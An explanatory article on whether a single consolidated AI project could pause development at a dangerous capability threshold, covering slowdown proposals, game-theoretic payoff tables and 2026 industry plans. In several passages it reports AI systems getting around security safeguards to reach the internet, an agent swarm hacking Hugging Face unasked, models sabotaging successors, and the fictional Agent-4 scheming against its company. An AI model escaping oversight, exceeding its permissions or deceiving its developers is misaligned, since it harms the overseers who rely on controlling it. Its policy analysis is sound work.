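# The ability to pause AI development at a dangerous threshold as an argument for a single project

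## What it means to stop at a capability threshold

A small number of companies compete to develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some people who study the dangers of AI argue that a single project should take over this work. They say one organisation could halt or slow it when the systems reach a dangerous level of capability, while competing companies could not. Others reply that competing companies could slow down together, or that governments could make them do so by law or treaty. Still others think that nobody should stop.

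Frontier developers are organisations whose AI models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Consolidation means bringing their work under one decision-maker in a single project. What stopping would mean, for such a project or for anyone else, depends on how a developer builds a model.

### What a developer does, and what a pause would halt

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses billions or trillions of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on some measure (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*).

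Developers do this in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Pretraining a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, whose combined calculating power the industry calls compute. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to high scores.

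The company's own staff then use the model, sometimes well before any customer has access to it. Later, the company releases it to the public and runs it for paying users, which engineers call inference.

A pause halts the work that raises capability while safety work continues. It would stop the pretraining and reinforcement learning of more capable models, but customers could keep using the models they already have. Internal use is harder to classify, because a pause has to allow a model to search for security flaws but forbid using the same model to write training code for its successor.

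In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggested a crude version that a regulator could enforce. The government would require companies to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave any remainder idle, so no company could train a frontier model. The group acknowledged that companies could still stockpile training data before the pause and that engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The rule would also block safety research that needs compute. The group would like to reserve some compute for that research but expects a regulator to struggle to do so, because much research improves both safety and capability.

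### Pauses, slowdowns and withheld releases

A developer that withholds a finished model from sale can still use it for research, so withholding a model is not by itself a pause. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withheld Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities in supposedly secure software, as Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But Anthropic's staff already had the model, and it was speeding up their research on later ones. In a poll of 130 people on its research teams that March, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

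A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately reduced rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The promise covers only the newest model, so the company can still use older models for that research during the 14 days.

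OpenAI had gone further in September with a pause limited to its own work. It suspended the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

In 2026, advocates of slowing down AI development often speak of "pacing", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training, only giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for slowing down. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, counts a temporary pause as the simplest of its four options for pacing.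 Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and is quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to putting on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

One of the AI Futures Project's methods for setting a reduced speed is to restrict how companies use their compute. They would have to devote, for example, at least 70 per cent to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for raising capability. Another method limits which models may do AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's two-week rule is a much weaker rule of the same kind.

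### The threshold and the loop

A critical capability threshold is a level of AI capability beyond which people consider further development unacceptably dangerous without new safeguards. A threshold concerns how capable a system is, while a slowdown concerns how fast capability grows. The two leading American developers have lately differed in which they emphasize, as the blogger Manton Reece (2026) noted in *Today's AI safety posts* when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published essays on the same day. Amodei worried mostly about speed, while OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, wanted limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

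Even if AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause, Amodei sees little value in pausing before there is something worth studying. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, since that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares safety research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly about the later stages, arguing that extra months are most useful when the risk is highest and when capable models can help with safety work. But a developer that waits for the most valuable moment has to recognise it when it comes.

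A threshold could be an AI system's ability to help with biological weapons or to break into computer networks. The threshold people name most often is the start of automated AI research, when AI systems do most or all of the work of designing and training better AI systems. Aguirre places a critical threshold at the point where AI systems become as competent at AI research as the humans who do it now, and expects runaway growth in capability to follow. The economics blog Noahpinion, introducing an essay by the think tank Institute for Progress, called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate.

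The reason lies in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Take a developer that has just finished a model, A:

1. Researchers give A part of the work of building the next model. It writes code, runs experiments and reports what helped.
2. The improvements go into the training of model B, which comes out more capable than A, including at AI research.
3. B takes over more of the work than A could manage and does it faster, so that model C arrives after a shorter wait.
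4. C does the same for model D, with less for people to do, until perhaps they only choose the goals, or not even those.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for the whole range from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says nobody has reached that point, though Claude already writes most of the company's code. The threshold lies somewhere between the two ends of this range, which is part of why it is hard to locate.

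The loop leaves less time to study each new model. Suppose a developer takes twelve months to build a new model, and its safety team needs three months to examine each one properly. If every model halves the time needed to build the next, successive models take twelve months, then six, three, and one and a half. The fourth model arrives before the team has finished examining the third, and every later model adds to the backlog. A waiting period like Amodei's keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, so that researchers have at least some days to study it first.

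No real developer could follow that schedule to the end, because its waits, though endless in number, add up to only twenty-four months. Training takes time on physical chips, and good ideas can shorten that time only so far. Anthropic expects that if the loop closed completely, the supply of compute would set the pace. Parts of the work that have not sped up also slow the rest, and Anthropic has found that its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Safety research may accelerate too. In one Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, and a team of AI agents closed 97 per cent. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The time spent studying each model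 therefore need not stay at three months. It is unclear whether it will shrink as fast as the waits, and much of the case for a pause depends on the suspicion that it will not.

Lost time is not the only worry, because a model that builds its successor can also pass on its faults. Anthropic fears that the rare cases in which current models act against their developers' intentions could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less understood. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that a model deliberately sabotages the work by steering its successor towards its own aims. Forethought, in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, added two dangers that would remain even if the models behaved well: a company could gain power faster than regulators could respond, and competitors who believed they must rush or fall behind could become less careful.

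Some researchers doubt that the loop will amount to much. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of boarding a "hype train", Scientific American reported. Another sceptic in the same article expected progress to continue, but wasn't sure it would speed up. Later evidence suggests that AI does speed it up. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. This shows that AI contributes to its own development, but the speed-up could stay at that level, and the worrying version of the loop requires each gain to produce a larger one.

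A plan to stop at a capability threshold must do more than name the threshold. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. One possible condition for lifting a pause is a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. The developer might write the safety case, but someone else would have to judge it.

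### Leads, and who would hold them

A developer that stops while others continue loses some of its lead, which is the time the next independent rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a company is six months ahead and stops for four, it restarts two months ahead, provided its rival keeps going at the old rate. If it stops for eight, it restarts in second place. Few developers would willingly give up their whole lead, so in practice the usable lead, the part a developer is willing to give up, limits how long it will stop.

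A lead can also shrink for reasons unrelated to stopping. A rival can steal the leader's model weights or train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is known as distillation. Because the definition counts only independent developers, when two leading companies merge, their lead becomes the distance to the nearest developer outside the merged company. Much of the case for consolidation comes from that change.

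How far away that outsider is depends on the kind of single project. The smallest change would be to merge rival firms under one board. The merged company would answer to its owners and the law of its home country, and foreign developers would remain outside it. A national project would put a government in charge, through ownership or direct control. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), though his reasons include jobs and the power of oligarchs. Foreign developers would still be rivals, and their own governments might now push them on.

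A project of allied states would pool the developers and compute of several friendly countries. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines a similar arrangement, in which a single Western project closely tied to the United States government would try to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). China would be the main rival left outside. Bringing China in would take a joint international project, which would require the American and Chinese governments to share control of a technology that each regards as vital to its security.

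None of the four exists. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had new models on the market, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. A nationalised or jointly governed developer remains a proposal.

Whether a single project would be worth creating for the sake of a pause depends on three questions. The first is whether it could stop in time and to any use, which would require noticing the threshold early enough and having a sufficient lead over the developers who remained outside. The second is whether separate developers could pause without merging. They would need verification, a way to check that the others had stopped, and some protection against breakout, in which a party that had agreed to halt resumes development secretly or openly. The third is whether a single project would choose to stop while investors or a government were waiting for the next model.

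## The case that only a single project can stop

The claim that consolidation would make stopping possible mostly turns up in pieces, such as a paragraph in a research agenda, a comment under an essay or one branch of a fictional scenario. Put together, the pieces form an argument with four premises:

1. At some level of capability, developers will need more time to make their next systems safe than a race will allow them.
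2. Stopping gains that time only if every developer near that level stops.
3. Nobody can rely on separate developers to stop together.
4. A single project with a lead over everyone outside it can stop.

Some people conclude from these premises that a single project is better able to stop than several developers are, and others that only a single project can stop. The weaker conclusion requires only that several developers would often fail to stop together and that one project would fail less often. The stronger one also requires that nothing else could make separate developers stop, including laws, treaties and promises that each developer can verify.

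The third premise therefore depends heavily on whether the separate developers are regulated. Companies left to themselves may well fail to stop together, but they might behave differently under a regulator. In a 2024 Forethought essay on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggested an arrangement in which several companies keep competing but need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. That body would decide when to stop, while the companies remained separate. Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but they listed the failure of such regulation among the main ways they could be wrong.

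### Who has to stop, and for how long

The need for time is the least disputed part of the argument. Hadshar and Davidson say the crucial period falls between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is particularly valuable. Anthropic has not proposed a merger, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it called in 2026 for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development and gave recursive self-improvement as a reason.

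*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains the need to be able to pause with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares how capable AI systems are with how capable a system people know how to make safely. AI research overall raises the first level, and safety research raises the second. The danger comes when the first exceeds the second, and a pause lets safety research catch up. The paper argues that racing weakens this restraint and also makes large parts of safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of evaluating risks, which helps little if a developer is afraid to stop when it finds a danger.

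There is also reason to expect pauses even if AI does not speed up its own development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined how the United States government should run such a project if it created one, without saying whether it should. She thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them. A project that requires a safety case before each step would then have to wait.

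The premise that everyone nearby must stop is harder to pin down, because who counts as nearby depends on how long the pause lasts. If the leader stops for six months, any developer less than six months behind can reach the threshold before the pause ends, while one two years behind can keep working without undermining the pause. A short pause might need the agreement of two or three companies, and one of several years might need that of every government that could build a large data centre.

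Most frontier companies have safety policies that commit them in principle to halt when a model crosses certain thresholds. But the thresholds are vague, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects competition to undermine them even if the companies made them precise. The version of Anthropic's policy she examined explicitly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. She argues that a government-run project could adopt one set of "pause thresholds" without giving the least careful company an advantage.

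### Two developers and a payoff table

An example from game theory shows when competition prevents a stop and when it only makes one difficult. Suppose two developers, A and B, reach the threshold together, and each must decide whether to stop or continue. Each developer's score measures how good the outcome is for that developer. If both stop, each gets 3, and if both continue, each gets 1. A developer that stops alone gets 0, because it loses its position and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. People disagree about x, the score for continuing alone.

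| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets x |
| A continues | A gets x, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose x is 2. A then does better by stopping if it expects B to stop (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and by continuing if it expects B to continue (1 rather than 0). This is an assurance game, in which both developers want to stop together, and each would continue only for fear that the other will.

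If A thinks B will stop with probability p, A gets 3p on average by stopping and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by continuing. Stopping is therefore better for A when p is above one half. A can also avoid having to estimate p by stopping first, in a way that B can check. B then gets 3 by stopping too and 2 by continuing, so B stops. When x is 2, trusted information is enough to get both to stop without merging.

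Now let x be 4. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, because A gets 4 instead of 3 if B stops and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same holds for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and information cannot solve it, because A would still do better by continuing even if it knew for certain that B had stopped.

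A regulator can solve this problem with a penalty. If it takes 1.5 points from any developer that continues, continuing alone is worth 2.5 and continuing together is worth −0.5, so each developer does better by stopping, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 point has the same effect.

A merger can also solve the problem. Someone who owned both developers would stop both, because their combined score is 6 if both stop, 4 if only one continues, and 2 if both continue. But if having only one continue scored 7 instead of 4, the owner would close one laboratory and continue with the other. A merger removes the conflict between the two developers but not the owner's own temptation to continue, and whether a real project would resist that temptation is a separate question.

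Whether x is closer to 2 or 4 depends largely on what a developer believes about the danger. A company that expects to lose control of any system past the threshold has little to gain by getting there alone, but one that expects to keep control could gain a great deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the present race as one between actors who "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down but cannot, because others would overtake them. For a developer that truly wishes to slow down, x is 2, but for one that only claims to, x may be 4. Both would say the same things in public, so an outsider can hardly tell them apart. A single developer with x at 4 is enough to prevent a stop, because it will continue, and its rival, expecting this, does better by continuing too.

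Developers do not need to merge in order to pause if they all fear the threshold and can check on each other. If they do not all fear it, penalties for continuing are an alternative to a merger, and a government can impose them within its own country. The claim that only a single project can stop is most plausible when developers are in different countries, because no authority stands above them and their governments.

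But an international merger is also the hardest to achieve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests a global development project as a possible way out of an agreement to limit AI, but says it would take perhaps unprecedented coordination between states. Such a project could also become powerful compared with any one of its member countries. If governments trusted each other enough to build it together, they might well have been able to stop without it.

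### Counting the developers

A simpler version of the case for consolidation does not depend on rivalry between developers. Each developer might fail to stop for its own reasons, such as a misread test result or a stubborn chief executive, so having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will fail.

Suppose five developers are near the threshold, and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping when it should. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A single project that was equally reliable would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping. To match it, each of the five would have to be almost 96 per cent reliable. The 80 per cent is invented for the example, but a single project is more likely to stop than all five at any level of reliability between zero and 100 per cent.

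The weak point is the assumption that developers decide independently. Frontier developers read the same research, answer to some of the same governments and would hear about an accident on the same day. If they always made the same decision, all five would stop 80 per cent of the time, as often as the single project. If a shared cause determined all their decisions half the time and they decided independently the other half, all five would stop about 56 per cent of the time.

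It can also help if developers see each other stop. If one developer has an 80 per cent chance of stopping first, and each of the other four then has a 95 per cent chance of following, all five stop about 65 per cent of the time. This fits the assurance game, in which seeing one developer stop makes stopping more attractive to the next.

Correlation can also work against a joint stop. If a developer gains most by continuing alone, each one that stops increases the reward for the last one still going. In the worst case, there is always exactly one holdout. Each of the five developers still stops 80 per cent of the time, but their 20 per cent chances of failure never overlap, so they add up to 100 per cent and a joint stop never happens.

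Merging may also change the 80 per cent chance of stopping. The people running a merged project would no longer fear their former rivals, which should make them more willing to stop. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams within one project could still race each other, and that stopping could become politically harder if a government had justified the merger as a way to beat China. Five independent developers that are each 80 per cent likely to stop have a 33 per cent chance of all stopping, so a merged project would have to be more than 33 per cent likely to stop to improve on them. If shared causes partly drove the five developers' decisions, the threshold would rise to 56 per cent. The case for the modest conclusion therefore depends on a guess about how likely a merged project would be to stop.

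The merger would also have to include the right developers. If it united four American companies but left out a Chinese one close behind, two projects would have to agree to stop instead of five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that both would stop is 64 per cent. The Chinese developer's decision would not matter only if the merged project's lead was longer than the pause. Whether merging would lengthen that lead is a separate question.

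### One decision instead of several

The advocates who come closest to the modest conclusion argue that an organisation with no domestic rival can react differently when something goes wrong. They say little about probabilities.

One commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's essay thought that if researchers in a central project noticed early signs of scheming, meaning that an AI system was secretly working against its developers, the project could more easily stop and investigate before continuing. Separate companies under strong oversight might manage the same, but the commenter expected it to be much harder, especially if most of the technical talent stayed in the companies instead of joining the overseer. The person they were answering still guessed that centralisation would bring advanced AI sooner overall. Another commenter expected a merged project to be slow even if nobody ordered it to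 slow down, and compared it to fusion research, which they believed had slowed to a crawl after the field centralised. Someone else replied that fusion may have centralised because it was hard. A slow project could also still pass a dangerous threshold without stopping.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, does not want the American government to take control of domestic AI development and race to dominate the technology. But it sees a similar advantage in such a national project. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if the project centralised development, it might be simpler to slow or halt AI in the United States later, because fewer developers would need to coordinate. If the project decided that its own plan was too dangerous, it could also switch to designing the technology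 needed to enforce a halt.

But they do not expect the project to be cautious. They describe it as a rush that leaves little time for care and makes problems harder to notice. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both in the national project and in a world like today's, where private companies race under light regulation. In their view, then, moving to a single project reduces the risk that others misuse the technology but does not lower the rating for loss of control. They support the claim that a single project would be easier to stop, but reject the idea that creating one would be a good way to bring about a stop.

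Companies could in principle form a single project voluntarily when the danger was close. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 Charter because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

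The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter assumes most of the argument for consolidation, which is that the final stretch of development needs time, that competition takes that time away, and that the company behind should therefore join the one in front. This would also disrupt the companies less than a merger arranged years in advance, since they would compete normally until the end. The clause's weaknesses are that it binds only OpenAI, and that OpenAI decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the other project deserves help. In a close race, each company can believe that it is the leader or that its rival is careless, and either belief gives it a reason not to join.

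### A lead to spend

The fourth premise also requires a lead, because a single project's decision to pause is of little use if a rival is about to overtake it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks an alliance of democracies needs a healthy lead over China partly so that it can "cash in" some of it for safety. It might delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability that he expects from automated AI research. Or it could devote a large share of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

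Aschenbrenner thinks the length of the alliance's lead could be decisive. A two-year lead would give it time for the six-month delay, but with only two months he expects it to race without pausing, for fear of what China would do with superintelligence.

He comes close to the strong conclusion because he also rejects the alternative, calling the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that by the time both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He adds that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. Both governments would face a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize for continuing alone. He calls an alliance with a healthy lead the main hope, "perhaps the only" one.

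The lead he describes could belong to several allied companies rather than a single project. He reaches the single project through a separate argument in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series. There he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argues that no startup can handle superintelligence.

The government might not gain the lead even if it did everything right. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the possibility that superintelligence takes much less compute to train than Aschenbrenner expected. In that case, the government could neither monopolise the technology nor stay far enough ahead of others. A single project could still stop, but somebody else would then take the lead.

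AI 2027, a fictional forecast that members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how consolidation might make a slowdown possible. In the story, an AI system called Agent-4 does most of the research at OpenBrain, a leading American company. Evidence grows that Agent-4 is working against the company, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from coordinating in secret, later shuts the system down, and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

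The American government consolidates the country's AI projects only after the slowdown has reduced OpenBrain's lead. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the projects of the five biggest trailing American companies. Their leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent catches up by December, but OpenBrain now has five times as much compute and slowly pulls ahead again by February 2028.

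In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain decides to slow down while five American rivals and a Chinese one are still running, under pressure from the public and from its own worried researchers. The merger comes afterwards, to repair the damage from slowing down. When the merged project reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some people beg for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. AI 2027 does not recommend this path, though it prefers the decision to slow down to racing. Because it is fiction, it can only present as plausible that a company could slow down before any merger and that a merged project could refuse to slow down again.

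### Whether the argument depends on attack being easier than defence

The claim that everyone near the threshold must stop assumes that a developer who passes it can badly hurt those who stopped. That would be true if advanced AI made attack easier than defence. If AI helped defenders more, for instance by letting them fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, a rival with a stronger model could do less harm.

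In the payoff table, better defence raises the score for stopping alone, say from 0 to 1.5. If continuing alone scores 2, each developer now does best by stopping, whatever the other does, so they don't need to merge or trust each other. If continuing alone scores 4, each developer would rather stop if its rival continues but continue if its rival stops, so one of them probably continues. A score of 4 would be hard to justify if defence were better, though, because much of the prize for continuing alone comes from the power to dominate everyone else.

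If five developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stop is 33 per cent, against 80 per cent for a single project. A single project therefore does better when everyone has to stop. If defence is strong enough for even a partial stop to be useful, the chance that nobody stops matters more. That chance is about one in 3,000 with the five developers and one in five with a single project.

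Another commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's essay offered an argument for fewer projects that explicitly assumes attack is easier than defence. Each independent effort to build AGI is like a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous systems, and if one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, fewer draws are better. If each draw has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, five independent draws produce at least one dangerous system about 41 per cent of the time. Developers who use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the figure closer to 10 per cent. If the safe systems could contain a dangerous one, a single dangerous system would no longer be enough for a catastrophe.

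Defence may not be so strong. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on it because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Defensive technology can also encourage a race when only one side has it. Aschenbrenner lists impenetrable missile defence among the inventions that could upset nuclear deterrence, because a country safe from retaliation could threaten others freely.

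Loss of control is the more serious difficulty, because a developer may lose control of its own system however well its rivals protect themselves. Its staff and customers are exposed first. Everyone else is safe only while their defences can cope with the escaped system, and a pause makes that harder. The developers who paused have stopped improving their models, but a system that escaped from a developer who continued may keep improving, so defences that were adequate at the start of the pause might fail a year later.

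So the argument needs only one kind of harm that the developers who stopped could not block, even if attack is not easier in every field. An uncontrolled system more capable than any of theirs is a likely candidate. But consolidation makes that harm worse in one respect, because if a single project failed to stop and lost control, no other developer would have a comparable system to use in defence. Hadshar and Davidson also observe that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes.

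## The case that competing companies can slow down together

Anyone who argues that separate developers can stop in time has to explain how they could rely on each other to stop. The usual answer is the two remedies from the payoff table. If every developer would stop once it trusted the others, outside inspectors can provide that trust. If some developer would rather continue alone, a law can penalize continuing. Dario Amodei proposed inspectors in September 2026 and a law in November. Several companies also halted parts of their own work that year, so the argument can now be compared with what companies have done.

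### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent it on alignment.

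His plan, which he linked to a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

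Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, recalled that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

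The evaluators matter because a rival cannot see whether a developer has stopped. A company could announce a pause and keep training, and its competitors would not find out until its next model appeared. An evaluator with staff access could check what the chips are doing and tell the rival that the company has stopped, without revealing how it trains its models. In the version of the payoff table where continuing alone scores 2, that is all the rival needs to know. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

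But the go-between has to see everything. The blogger Zvi called the commitment excellent but complained that it had not fully held up in practice. The companies gave evaluators less access than employees have, because even a company with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect. A milder form of the same problem affected METR's November finding about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic kept much of the supporting evidence out of the public report for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

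Of these two shortfalls, METR's lack of access is more serious than the public's. If METR has seen the evidence and the public has not, a rival who trusts METR can still rely on its verdict. If METR has not seen part of the company's work, nobody outside the company can say what happens there, and a secret training run is most likely to be in the part that the company calls too sensitive to show.

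### A waiting period set by law

Amodei had hoped in September that companies could set voluntary standards while legislators worked on something slower. By 30 November he was arguing that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

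1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and not only before selling it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
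4. A significantly more capable model could not help to build later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching gains in safety.

The wait is the new idea, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. How much it slows development depends on what the older models can do in the meantime. If each model halves the time needed to build the next, developers using the previous model during the wait work at half speed instead of stopping. A 90-day wait therefore delays each generation by about 45 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by one week. Once models take less than 90 days to build, the older model may finish the successor before the wait is over, and several unstudied models can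 accumulate. So the rule gives researchers 90 days to study each model before it helps build others, but it does not keep successive models 90 days apart.

That is probably why Amodei wants the agency to be able to extend the wait, and why the second and fifth principles matter more to anyone who wants an actual stop. A regulator that could refuse a training run at a threshold could do what advocates of consolidation want from a single project while the companies stayed separate. Hadshar and Davidson considered a similar arrangement in 2024, in which a central body would approve each significantly more capable model. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for them. He suggests the agency could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

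Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the regulator would become the single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei had a great deal to say about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the switch. This is a fair worry, but it counts even more heavily against a single project, where the people with that power would also want the next model. Le Pogam also complained that rules written for companies with many lawyers would shut out newcomers. The exemption for smaller companies partly answers this, since a start-up would carry no burden until it came near the frontier, though it would then face the full burden at once.

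Zvi doubts that the rules would be effective. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and he thinks Anthropic showed how when it wrote a compliance framework for California's AI safety law and kept a separate policy of its own. He supports compulsory assessments and audits but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough, and what would happen to the company if it is not.

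Others doubt Amodei's motives. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated global slowdown earlier in 2026, with proof that the leading companies had slowed, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI accused Anthropic of lobbying for minimal oversight whatever its essays said. As evidence of a gap between the company's words and its lobbying, Diario TI cited an Anthropic draft bill, revealed in October, that would have overridden state AI laws. In his November essay, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can build on. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Whether the October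 draft contradicted that position depends on how strong its federal rules were.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the motive matters less for a law than for a voluntary promise. If Congress enacted the 60-to-90-day wait, the law would bind Anthropic whatever its chief executive privately hoped. The lobbying matters because it affects whether Congress passes that law.

### A ceiling agreed between laboratories

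A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a plan that relies on agreement between companies. They want to limit how much more intelligent AI systems may be than people, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if nobody understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered control of the future.

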